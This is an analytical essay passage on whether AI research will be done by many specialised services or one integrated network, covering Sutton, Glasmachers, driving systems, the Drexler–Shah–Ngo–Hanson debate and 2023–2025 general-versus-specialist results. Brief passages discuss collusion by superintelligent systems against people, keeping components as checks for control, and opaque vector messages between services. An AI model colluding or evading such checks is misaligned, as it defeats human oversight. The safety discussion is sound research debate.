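In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from such cases that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. He attributed this mainly to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computation can improve their systems only by adding human knowledge. He argued that this helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search or learning.

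Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks that relied even less on such knowledge later overtook the statistical methods.

In the essay, Sutton warns against building what people think they know about a subject into a system. The warning applies directly to the pronunciation dictionary, and to any interface added because a designer believed that thought must pass through certain steps. But he does not claim that a system should be one network. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 ran a massive search on special hardware, and the later successes in Go that he praises combined search with a learned judgement of positions. A group of agents that divide up a task for themselves would be consistent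 with his advice, but a single network full of hand-designed chemistry would not.

AlphaFold 2 fits Sutton's lesson poorly. Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in, but AlphaFold 2's structure module has one built in, so if the protein rotates, the prediction rotates with it. Jumper and colleagues say their physical and geometric assumptions let the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. Sutton could answer that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. He gave no dates, so a success like this can't refute him, and the lesson is also of limited use for predicting which design will win in a given year.

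In 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this history to argue against Drexler's AI services model. But each of these networks replaced the divisions inside a single task, which leaves a gap in any such argument. For example, researchers still choose which protein to study with AlphaFold 2 and what to do with the structure it predicts.

### When training fails or needs too many examples

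A system can contain the right parts and still fail to learn when all of them train at once. Glasmachers (2017) demonstrated this in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* with a tiny network that had to pass one of ten symbols through four units and then reproduce it. One such network learned easily, but when he stacked several and trained them together, training time grew about tenfold with each one added. With five, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion steps.

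He then put the same modules on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy when trained alone. With two extra modules, only three runs in ten learned to tell all the digits apart, and with four, none of the layers learned anything. Each module's corrections pass through the other modules, so they are of little use until those modules work.

In his last experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves to reach a goal. One module learned to predict the effects of moves and another learned to choose them. Each learned perfectly if the other was already trained, but when both were trained together, they succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot ended up just turning on the spot, which avoided penalties, so the predicting module got no data from the parts of the board it needed to learn about.

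Glasmachers called his test problems somewhat contrived and left open whether real systems would reach such limits. AlphaFold 2, with 48 large blocks trained together, shows that depth alone does not prevent end-to-end training from working. But Glasmachers also proposed training simple modules first, which resembles what the Aardvark team did.

Joint training may also need more examples. Recent mathematical work studies a learner that must discover a rule and apply it *T* times in a row. The learner sees either a record of every step or only the starting point and the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rules, the number of examples needed does not grow with *T* if the learner sees full records. If it sees only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to *T*, so a task of a thousand steps might need a thousand times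 as many. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that even with enough examples, finding the rule from final answers can take an impractical amount of computation.

There is also a ceiling on the penalty. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that, for *M* steps and a permitted error rate *ε*,

*m<sub>final</sub>(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) × (1 + m<sub>steps</sub>(ε/24))*,

where *m<sub>final</sub>* and *m<sub>steps</sub>* are the numbers of examples needed with final answers and with full records. For a thousand steps and an error rate of 1%, the first factor is four million, so the ceiling is high. Sometimes there is no penalty at all. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that differ in their first step but all give the same answer after the second. Someone who wants only the answer has nothing to learn, while someone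 who wants the individual step may need many examples.

These results are a reason to record intermediate steps, but a single network can learn from those records just as several can. AlphaFold 2 did this by training on distances as well as coordinates.

For research, the shortage of finished examples may be the more serious problem. AlphaFold 2 could learn from about 175,000 known structures. Far fewer are known for RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is probably the main reason neural networks still did no better than traditional methods on RNA in 2024. The hospital in the drug project might have only five past drug searches with known outcomes, but it would need thousands to train its whole project end to end.

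### Self-driving cars

Engineers have tried both end-to-end training and hand-built pipelines for driving, where training examples are plentiful but the permitted failure rate is extremely low. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle from sensor images. But three decades later, according to *Knowledge accumulating* (2021), the most popular design had four hand-built parts, one each for locating the car, perceiving its surroundings, planning and control.

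Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems, made a mathematical case for separate parts in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). If *ε* is the highest acceptable failure rate, a system that fails twice that often will fail once in every 1/(2*ε*) examples on average, so a tester with fewer examples cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Training would probably take several orders of magnitude more examples.

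In a system with separate parts, an accident may require several things to happen together. Another car must be in a dangerous position, the camera module must miss it, and so must the radar module. If *z₁* to *z<sub>T</sub>* are these events, then

*P(accident) ≤ c<sup>T</sup> × P(z₁) × … × P(z<sub>T</sub>)*,

where *c* limits how much more likely each event becomes when the others have occurred. With three events that each have a probability of one in a million, and *c* equal to 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would establish this with 95% confidence. Someone testing only the complete system would have to wait for about 750 million billion examples, on average, to see a single failure.

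Nearly all of the saving depends on *c* being small. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one car in a million, and all of these misses happen in a kind of storm that accounts for one example in 100,000. Each sensor then misses a tenth of the cars in such storms. Even if their misses within the storm are unrelated, both miss the same car once in ten million examples, which is 100,000 times as often as if their misses were independent overall. A tester would have to wait for many joint failures to discover this, and the argument was meant to avoid that wait.

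The proof also leaves a chance that the car fails even though every module has worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this chance is close to zero and give a bursting tyre as an example, but it also includes failures caused by any danger for which the designers built no module.

Carmakers have since adopted much more end-to-end training, though they disagree about what should remain separate. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI software, described a single network that turns camera images and other sensor data into driving commands and is trained by using errors in those commands to adjust every layer. He argued that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define, and gave the example of birds on a road, which might be about to cross or might intend to stay. A perception module that reported only "bird" and a position would omit that difference.

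Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an account of its design in December 2025. Waymo also sends training errors back through the whole model, but the model produces descriptions that people can read, such as a list of nearby objects and the layout of the road. A separate layer checks each path the model proposes before the car follows it. Waymo therefore trains perception and planning together, which Mobileye's engineers wanted to keep distinct in 2016. It
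 instead separates the driving model from the layer that checks it.

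## The dispute of 2019: a network of services or one integrated system

By 2019, single networks had taken over every stage of tasks such as transcribing speech and translating text. A research project contains many tasks of that size, and early that year several AI safety researchers debated whether one system would eventually take over all of them.

The engineer Eric Drexler started the argument with *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that general AI would consist of many task-focused systems, which he called comprehensive AI services. He was arguing against the expectation that AI research would end in an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that could do any intellectual task, pursue its own goals and improve itself. Much of his report is about safety, but he also argued that a collection of services could do anything such an agent could, so developers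 would have little practical reason to build the agent.

In a summary with the same title as the report, Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. These bounds don't limit the knowledge a service can use. A superb translation service might draw on a great deal of history, engineering and science, but only to translate. Shah also separated two disagreements that the word "agent" conflates: whether systems will be modular or integrated, and whether an integrated system would have long-term goals. Only the first bears on whether one network could do research.

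### Making new services is also a task

Drexler argued that a collection of services can be general, even though nobody will have built a service for a task that has only just come up, because research and development is itself a set of tasks. Producing a new service involves working out what it is for, designing and building it, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback and improving it. As AI systems take over these tasks, the collection comes to include services that develop other services. It can then acquire any skill that someone asks for, without any single service needing every skill.

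Suppose the hospital in the drug project needs a model of how a drug spreads through damaged lungs, and none exists. One service could gather the data, another could choose a network design and train it, and a third could test the result. The hospital would then use the new model like any other.

This makes part of the argument true by definition. The collection may contain services that build anything, including an AGI agent, so no task can be beyond it. Drexler accepted this and wrote that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps as infeasible.

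Researchers can still compare the speed and quality of the two kinds of system by giving both a new task and measuring how long each takes to do it well. If the collection needs a month to gather data and train a network, and a single general model can do the job after reading a page of instructions, the collection is comprehensive but too slow to compete.

### Joining parts and hiding them

Some critics had objected that developing so many separate systems would be expensive. Drexler thought this objection wrongly assumed that developers would start with a finished, all-purpose system and do extra work to divide it. They were starting instead with separate programs for vision, planning and speech, and could make a car that drives and talks by joining them.

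This was a fair description of AI development at the time, but it would no longer be convincing if developers first built one broad system and then adapted it to each task. Conway's law is another reason for caution, since the division into parts may only reflect how the developers were organized into teams.

Drexler also argued that a single agent only looks simpler than a collection. A system that improves itself must contain something that does AI research, such as proposing and testing changes. A system that understands both chemistry and statistics must hold both kinds of knowledge and coordinate them. Calling either system one agent hides these mechanisms without removing them. He also thought that if a task divides naturally, an opaque system that performs it will reproduce the division internally.

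His most striking example was a translation network that Noam Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It was a mixture of experts with several thousand small networks. Nobody gave the small networks different jobs, but during training they specialised in different features of grammar and meaning. However, a single training process shaped them all, and nobody could have bought one of them from another supplier. So although the example is good evidence that labour can divide inside a network, it is poor evidence that separately built systems will do the work.

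Researchers could check the claim about the box by looking inside large networks. If they found groups of weights that each did a recognisable job and exchanged little information with the rest, these would resemble Drexler's services. If the same weights handled both chemistry and statistics, the network would have merged the skills. AlphaFold 2 suggests a case in between, because it kept the old pipeline's distance estimates without being limited to them.

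### What "end to end" means for a broad ability

Drexler accepted end-to-end training as a way to make individual services, but he doubted that the phrase had a clear meaning for a system with general abilities. Training needs an input, an output and a measure of error, and translation has all three. A system that holds conversations, drives cars and does AI research has many kinds of input and output, and there is no obvious way to weigh a dull remark against a minor collision in a single measure of error.

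If *L₁* to *L<sub>n</sub>* are the errors on *n* tasks, a training program for one network will usually try to reduce a weighted sum of them,

*L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w<sub>n</sub>L<sub>n</sub>*.

Somebody has to choose the weights *w*, and different tasks may require opposite changes to the same parameter. Suppose that a small increase in one parameter raises the driving error at a rate of 3 and lowers the conversation error at a rate of 2. With equal weights, the program will lower the parameter, which improves driving and worsens conversation. Drexler mentioned that when DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, its researchers could not simply rescale the scores and add them up, and had to keep adjusting them during training.

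In his correspondence with Shah, he added that end-to-end training had succeeded on chains, where each stage feeds the next and a single final error can correct them all, whereas a broad collection of services has more of them side by side than in sequence. A service that models human behaviour might supply a driving system, a tutor and a hospital, each with a different final error.

Large language models have since avoided much of this problem. Questions, essays, programs and proofs are all text, so one network can learn to produce them all by predicting the next token, with one format and one measure of error. This doesn't settle whether training on one task helps or hinders the others. If adding chemistry to the training text makes a network better at statistics, or at least no worse, a single network has an advantage that Drexler doubted, but his argument holds if every added field makes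 the network worse at the others.

He also thought that a skill is best learned in depth, outside any one application, and then reused. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a network trained only on driving may model their behaviour poorly. A system trained on playgrounds would have a better model, which the car could use. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics might struggle to discover the mathematics it needs, and would do better to use a system specialised in mathematics.

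This is a good argument against a network that learns only from its own task, but a weaker one against a general network, which could learn from both roads and playgrounds. To find out whether the benefit comes from keeping the models separate or from broader data, researchers would have to compare three driving systems: one trained only on roads, one that can call a separate model of human behaviour, and one trained on everything. If the second did no better than the third, the benefit would come from the broader data.

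### How a task finds its service

A collection of thousands of services is useful only if each request reaches the right one. Drexler proposed representing both tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and training the system that produces them so that a task ends up close to the services suited to it. The usual measure of closeness between a task *q* and a service *k* is cosine similarity,

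*cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)*,

where *q · k* is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bars stand for length. Suppose the hospital's request for binding estimates has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). A chemistry service at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to it, and a weather service at (0, 0.6, 0.8) has 0.36, so the request goes to the chemistry service. Real vectors have up to thousands of entries. With a thousand, the similarity of two random vectors is typically only about 0.03 in size, so a high value is unlikely to be an accident.

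Drexler pictured services as tiles covering this space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services and gaps for tasks that no service can yet do. To fill the gaps, he proposed slower and more expensive services that can train a new network on request, backed by full AI research systems that search for new designs. The matching was already practical. A recent algorithm could find the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

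But shopping is an easier case than research, because a shopper knows roughly what to look for and loses little from a poor recommendation. In the drug project, somebody has to realise that kidney disease matters before there is any request to match. Records of failed projects would show how serious this problem is. Better matching would fix most failures if they came from sending a well-framed request to the wrong service, but if most came from a question that nobody asked, the system would need a component that understands the whole project.

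Drexler thought people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make building them easier. But he forecast that services would reach very high ability first, and that the agents would then add little.

### Shah's case for integration

Shah accepted that services would come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. But he claimed that, with enough computing power, data and model size, an opaque and well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any particular task. He concluded that integrated systems would gradually replace the services. He gave four reasons, which he described as a mixture of evidence and intuition.

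He began with the gains from end-to-end training in computer vision, language processing and robotics. This is his best evidence, but it comes from single tasks. An equivalent test for research would be to train the parts of a whole project separately, then together, and see whether the joint version found better drugs. If joint training improved each step but not the whole project, the gains in those earlier fields would be a bad guide to research.

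He next cited his impression that many academics who work across disciplines carry ideas and intuitions from one field into another, and make large contributions that more experienced specialists could not. If so, patterns of problem-solving transfer between fields, and a system trained in both fields should benefit. But people remember the borrowed ideas that worked, and a fair count would include the failures. For AI, a more direct comparison would set one network trained in two fields against two specialist networks that can query each other freely.

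Shah also pointed to psychology, which he described as an attempt to make people's knowledge of one another explicit and modular. He thought that after a huge amount of work, its theories were still far worse than the implicit understanding everyone has. Researchers could test this by comparing how well the theories and ordinary intuition predict what particular people will do next. Even if intuition predicted better, that would count only against dividing a problem at boundaries that somebody has to be able to state, because Drexler allowed the inside of a service to be completely opaque.

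Finally, Shah considered the strongest evidence for the other side, which is that people do large tasks in a very structured way. He hypothesized that people lack the computing power, data and brain size to benefit from a less structured approach. This would explain away an objection to integration, but would not itself support integration. The hypothesis can be tested, because it implies that as networks grow, they should gain less from having a task of fixed difficulty divided up for them.

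Shah's claim was about performance at the task itself. He agreed that a structured system will generalise better to conditions unlike those in training, which makes it more robust and more flexible. That advantage matters little in speech recognition, where next year's recordings will resemble this year's, but it could matter much more in research, where the aim is to study new conditions. The hospital, for example, is studying a virus that no training data describes. Shah's claim is safest for the routine parts of such a project, though it could extend further if a network's training were so broad that very little remained outside it.

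Shah's claim is about "any particular task", so it could be true of every task in a world that still contains a collection of services. One integrated network might be best at translation, another at driving and another at predicting protein shapes. Shah and Drexler disagree only about tasks as large as a whole research project.

Two years later Shah restated the claim in a form that is easier to check. For each task there is some level of data, computing power and model size above which the integrated system does better on the kind of cases it trained on, and this level rises with the difficulty of the task. Write *s(d)* for the level that a task of difficulty *d* requires, and *S(t)* for what developers can afford in year *t*. Integrated systems then win wherever

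*s(d) < S(t)*.

As *S(t)* grows, they take over harder tasks, while people use structured systems to attempt even harder ones. Shah expected this pattern to continue up to human-level AI and a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

On Shah's account, the most impressive system in any given year may well be modular, so pointing to one does not refute him. Testing his view requires following one task over several years. If a modular system's early lead shrinks each time developers train a larger network, that supports him, but if the lead holds steady or widens through several large increases in scale, that counts against him. He could still reply that the scale was too small, because he never said how much is enough.

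### Are distant skills linked?

Drexler's main reply to Shah was that distant skills contribute little to one another. His examples included organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek, particle physics, image interpretation, algorithm design and traffic planning. He wrote that direct links between such skills are likely to be sparse, particularly for services that do concrete work rather than manage other services. He attributed the sparseness to the tasks themselves, not to the limits of human minds. Shah thought it came from those limits, but said he did not know how to argue the point further.

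Neither of them had a measurement, and Simon had left much the same question open in 1962. Sparse links could still be valuable. If only one pair of skills in a hundred has a useful link, a hundred skills have about 50 such links. A designer who doesn't know which pairs those are cannot build interfaces for them in advance. A single network might learn the links in training, if the data included enough examples that depended on them. A collection of services might also manage, if they could query each other in ordinary language and did so when needed.

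One commenter on Shah's summary suggested an experiment that would connect the internal layers of two networks that do unrelated tasks, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, and then train them further. If the game network's calculations are useful for translation, training should strengthen the connections, and the size of the connecting weights would show how much the tasks have in common.

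The proposal needs some additions before it could settle the question. Large weights between the networks would not prove that they share a skill, because a big network can make some use of almost any extra numbers. A fair control would connect the translator to an untrained network of the same size. Researchers should also compare the number of translation errors with and without the connection, since that is the result that matters. They would have to decide what input the game network receives while the translator processes Greek. If connecting many pairs of trained networks brought no more benefit than connecting untrained ones, that would support Drexler's view that the links are sparse.

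Another commenter asked why the choice had to be between services and end-to-end training. A language service might supply a text classifier, a spelling corrector and a translator, and each could send its errors back to improve the language service for all three. Developers might train some groups of services together and leave others separate, which would allow a range of designs between the two extremes. Shah broadly agreed, but expected such a system to become harder to understand, because joint training would increasingly adapt the shared representation to the services that used it.

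Drexler himself had moved partway towards this position. He argued that any mechanism that integrates skills inside an opaque agent could integrate services just as well. Services could exchange vectors instead of words, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. In a later remark in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he saw strong advantages in letting systems communicate in vectors, which are more expressive than words. He thought a capable system could probably explain such messages to people, but that relying on this would be unwise.

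Shah answered that the more developers integrate the services, the more opaque the whole becomes, until nobody can be sure what information a given service lacks. By this point the two men nearly agreed about performance. Services that train together and exchange long lists of numbers resemble the layers of one network. A simple test of whether a service is still separate would be to replace it with an equally good one built independently, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The service was a module if the system works as before, and part of an integrated system if it fails.

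### Ngo on whole ideas and shared faculties

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For instance, a network might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding law as people do. But he expected unified systems to overtake the services eventually.

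One of his reasons was that many complex tasks do not separate into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and general background, and that impression kept changing. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the comments. The hospital has a similar difficulty if each new paper changes which patients' records look strange.

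This can be measured by having one agent read and write, having another write from the first agent's notes, and comparing the results for notes of different lengths. If the second agent's writing is as good as the first's once the notes are a few pages long, the task can be divided, though doing so adds some reading. If it is as good only when the notes contain nearly everything the first agent read, Ngo is right about that task.

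He said that general AI might well contain modules, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people choose the modules and interfaces, or even understand them. In his view, people aren't clever enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like, so training will find better ones. And without the requirement that each service perform a specific, known task, every lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the AI services model would exclude almost nothing.

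Engineers could test this by building the same system twice, once with message formats they specified and once with formats the parts learned. The Aardvark weather system offers partial evidence, since joint training across boundaries that people had chosen improved its forecasts only modestly. But its modules still had to communicate through a grid of weather quantities, so the experiment doesn't show how much an unrestricted interface would have helped.

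Ngo's objection from shared faculties begins with the fact that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient. A merged system that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, because nobody would have to keep retraining it, but it would no longer be a service.

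Drexler had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of fact. If many tasks need the same skill, he saw that as a reason to build it once and let other services call on it. Whether this works depends largely on how much information a service needs about a task before it can help. A calculator needs only the numbers. A reasoning service might need the papers, the records and the laboratory's notes to judge whether a surprising assay result is an error. The shared skills that matter can stay separate if they are like arithmetic, but separating them achieves little if a reasoning service is useful only when it receives all the information its caller has.

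Ngo also argued that the component combining the services would need a broad understanding of the world to make them perform well on new tasks, and might have to follow a plan for a long time. He guessed that Drexler would reply that this overseer is itself made of bounded services. The disagreement would then return to how well a system divided this way can compete with an integrated one. Engineers could test where a system's general ability lies by swapping parts for weaker ones. If a weaker overseer ruins the system and weaker specialists barely affect it, most of that ability is in the overseer.

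He also argued that AI might turn out like the human species, the only general intelligence anyone knows of, which consists of individuals with open-ended goals. Shah sided with Drexler on this point and thought the development of earlier technologies was a better guide than evolution. The two could not settle the question, because no earlier technology had been able to do all human tasks either.

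### Hanson on lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson saw the whole dispute as a disagreement about the size of the natural "lumps" of work. A task is lumpy if it covers a wide range of activity and would be much less efficient if split among several services. Drexler expected small lumps, while his critics expected large ones.

Hanson compared this with an old question about companies. Marx and Engels predicted that capitalism would concentrate each industry in one monopoly and eventually merge the monopolies into a few giant firms. Economists have since studied when a firm does better to make something than to buy it. A firm tends to make things itself if they need close coordination with its central decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson wrote that, because of such effects, most scholars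 no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge.

The same comparison works for AI systems. Let *C(A)* and *C(B)* be the costs of doing tasks *A* and *B* in separate systems, *C(A, B)* the cost of doing both in one, and *H* the cost of passing information between separate systems, including the mistakes that this causes. One system is cheaper if

*C(A, B) < C(A) + C(B) + H*.

Shared faculties, as Ngo described them, reduce the left side. Tasks that depend on an overall impression increase *H*. If Drexler is right that distant skills are barely linked, *H* is small, and specialisation reduces *C(A)* and *C(B)*. So the answer can differ between pairs of tasks. One network might both read papers and propose drugs, while binding estimates stay separate.

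Hanson thought AI safety researchers were too quick to treat past patterns in business and software as irrelevant. He wrote that beginning programmers also overestimate how easily they can build large systems without structure. He added that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and he expected systems of much wider scope to need more structure.

The comparison is useful, but firms stay small partly because managers can't follow everything that happens in a large company and employees have interests of their own. Large programs without structure fail partly because programmers can no longer understand them. A trained network might escape some of these human limits. But it has others, because changing one ability may alter the rest, and its owners must then test everything again.

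Hanson's view is also one of the easiest to check against the market, because AI companies routinely choose whether to make or buy the components of their products. The lumps are small if products contain more separately trained models each year and companies buy many of them from outside suppliers, and large if one general model keeps taking over jobs that used to have their own models. Hanson warned against reading too much into either trend, because particular kinds of system have often become more or less integrated without systems in general doing the same.

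Hanson also quoted the blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Drexler had only mildly persuaded. McCluskey suspected that modularity matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software. He also worried that if people had to approve each sub-task in a search for a cancer cure, the cure might arrive hours or months later than one from a single agent. How much the delay matters depends on how long the other steps take. In the drug project, an hour spent checking the list of candidates is trivial if the assay takes a week. In a project that runs entirely on computers, the same hour could be most of the total time.

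### Strong services and weak services

Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. Ensuring that each service is safe by itself gets harder as the services become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The dilemma's claim about weak services concerns capability, so researchers could test it by building collections from components of different strengths and giving them all the same research problem. If many weak services, arranged well, matched one strong model, developers could avoid the dilemma. If the results depended almost entirely on the strongest component, no matter how many others were added, developers would have a reason to keep strengthening that component.

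In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a sharper version of the objection in a post made up mostly of invented conversations with other researchers. He told an "imaginary Eric" that if developers split AI into separate services, he expected them either to "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", so that the services would not matter, or to end up with enough general intelligence in one service to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals and that the imaginary people were not the real ones.

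Soares's version assumes that intelligence has a core that a system either contains or lacks, while Ngo's requires only a gradual trade-off. If Soares is right, a collection of specialists should keep failing at unfamiliar problems, even as developers add more specialists, until one component becomes general enough. The collection should then improve abruptly. Steady improvement as developers add and refine specialists would suggest that there is no such core, or that a collection can do without it.

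Drexler replied in a comment that Soares had mixed up the AI services model with a separate argument about collusion. That argument is that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude against people under conditions that are quite natural to arrange. It does not assume that anyone must limit the components' intelligence.

Drexler's reply answers the charge that his proposal depends on weak components, but it somewhat weakens his case on capability. If one component can do a whole research project, the others may be there mainly to compete with it and check its work, and the reason for having them is control. His claim that developers would gain nothing from a single general system then has to rest on his other arguments, especially the one about sparse links.

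He revisited his model four years after publishing it, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*. OpenAI had released its first paper on the language model GPT-2 only a month after his report. He judged that his abstract picture of how people develop and organise AI still fitted quite well, although systems based on language models had turned out very different from what he expected. In 2019 he had thought it natural for different networks to choose Go moves, identify faces and translate English into French. By 2023 people were asking a single general model to translate, write programs and explain chemistry.

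## General models and the case for specialists, 2020 to 2026

One model could do all these things because of how developers pre-trained it. In pre-training, a language model reads a text and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of *T* tokens, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce

*L = −Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)*,

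where the sum runs over all *T* positions. The total is small if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. Nobody labels the text by subject or decides which skills the model should learn. But predicting the word after "The French for kidney is" takes some French, and predicting the last line of a worked calculation takes some arithmetic. A model that reads enough varied text therefore acquires many skills at once.

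OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, could often continue a pattern from a few examples in its context, such as three English sentences with their French translations. This required no change to its parameters. If a prompt was not enough, developers could fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. In Drexler's account, a hospital that needed a new skill had to wait while other services gathered data and trained a network. With a pre-trained model, the hospital could often write a page of instructions instead.

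### Barnett's revision and Drexler's reassessment

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett revised the AI services model to account for pre-training. Drexler's report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, though he acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this. Barnett thought training models this way would be extremely wasteful once good models became expensive to train.

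He illustrated the point with a made-up example in which automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. One task costs the same either way, but ten cost $10 trillion with separate models and about $1 trillion with a shared one. Companies using separate models would automate tasks one by one as each became profitable, whereas with a shared model they could automate almost everything soon after the first task. Barnett pointed out that this would be one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

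He still expected specialised models, because a large general model is expensive to run. Translation probably needs much less computing power than managing a company, so a developer would adapt the general model to translation and then shrink it. His revision therefore kept the services but derived most of them from the same general model. Any flaw in that model could turn up in all the services derived from it.

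One commenter thought Barnett had judged Drexler too leniently. The commenter argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was already more unified than a reader of the 2019 report would have expected, because all its copies had the same parameters and memories. The commenter also said the field consisted of three big companies with three big models instead of many separate services. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was general but not unified, since it performed bounded tasks and its copies did not act together. He added that human assistants are versatile too, and human work is still divided.

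Barnett's answer counts against the idea of a single agent with its own goals, but it doesn't support the expectation of many separately built networks. A hundred copies of GPT-4 with different instructions would be a hundred agents, but they would all use the same network. The number of companies matters less, because Drexler's model could describe a collection of services inside a single firm.

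In his own reassessment that year, Drexler conceded that the range of services one general model could provide considerably weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a single agent merely hides the complexity of a collection. He also wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. But developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and prompts, and he concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

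If every adapted copy of a general model counts as a separate service, almost nothing could refute the AI services model. A more informative question is whether a model built or tuned for one field outperforms a general model there.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), Bloomberg trained it on a mixture of financial and general data, and it significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, had no special financial training, but it soon beat BloombergGPT on several of the same tests, including one that requires calculations from company reports. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so the result might show only that a larger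 and more expensive model beats a smaller one.

In medicine, Google made a specialist model, Med-PaLM 2, by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical tasks. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 that contains nothing specific to medicine. A program finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt as examples. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning. The program repeats the question with the answer options in different orders and takes the most common answer.

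With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%, which cut the error rate from 13.5% to 9.8%. Part of the gain came from the prompting, which adds a small system around the model. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) adds that medical pre-training had been crucial for small models, but that larger general models could do better on such tests without it. Shah made a similar prediction in 2021, writing that the integrated system wins above a certain scale. However, a multiple-choice exam is a narrow test of medicine, and its questions suit a model trained on a great deal of text.

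### From AlphaProof to Gemini Deep Think

Google DeepMind entered specialist systems in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and a general model in 2025. Contestants in the Olympiad, a competition for school students, attempt six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* introduced the two specialists, AlphaProof for formal reasoning and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. After two to three days of computing, the systems had solved four problems and earned 28 points.

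For the 2025 contest, DeepMind used an advanced version of its general model Gemini in a mode called Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked directly from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five problems and earned 35 points within the 4.5 hours that human contestants get.

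DeepMind specially prepared this version of the general model by training it further on theorem-proving and problem-solving data, giving it access to a collection of good solutions, and adding hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. The two contests also had different problems, and the scores differ by only seven points, the value of one problem. The more striking change is that the general model took less time and needed neither experts to restate the problems nor a separate system for geometry.

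But the change also removed an automatic check, since a computer can verify a proof in Lean, while the organisers of the Olympiad had to grade Gemini's proofs by hand. In Dong-Ilbo's *스스로 문제 풀고 지식 쌓는 AI*, a Korean newspaper article, the mathematician Sang-il Oum says AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove any known theorem that is missing from Lean's library, while Gemini can cite the theorem as a mathematician would. He expects AlphaProof to speed up as the library grows, and thinks formal proof may be the better way to accumulate mathematical knowledge in the long run. That is a reason to keep Lean and its checker, but a general model could learn to write Lean too.

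### Chemistry models that lost to their own ancestors

Chemists often give molecules to language models in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The amino acid alanine, for example, is CC(N)C(=O)O. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) uses such strings to test whether models can work out a molecule's structure. Its 5,111 questions ask a model to count features such as rings, identify the atoms that belong to a feature, or produce a molecule that meets given conditions. The paper tests 27 general models and 11 chemistry models, all with publicly available parameters.

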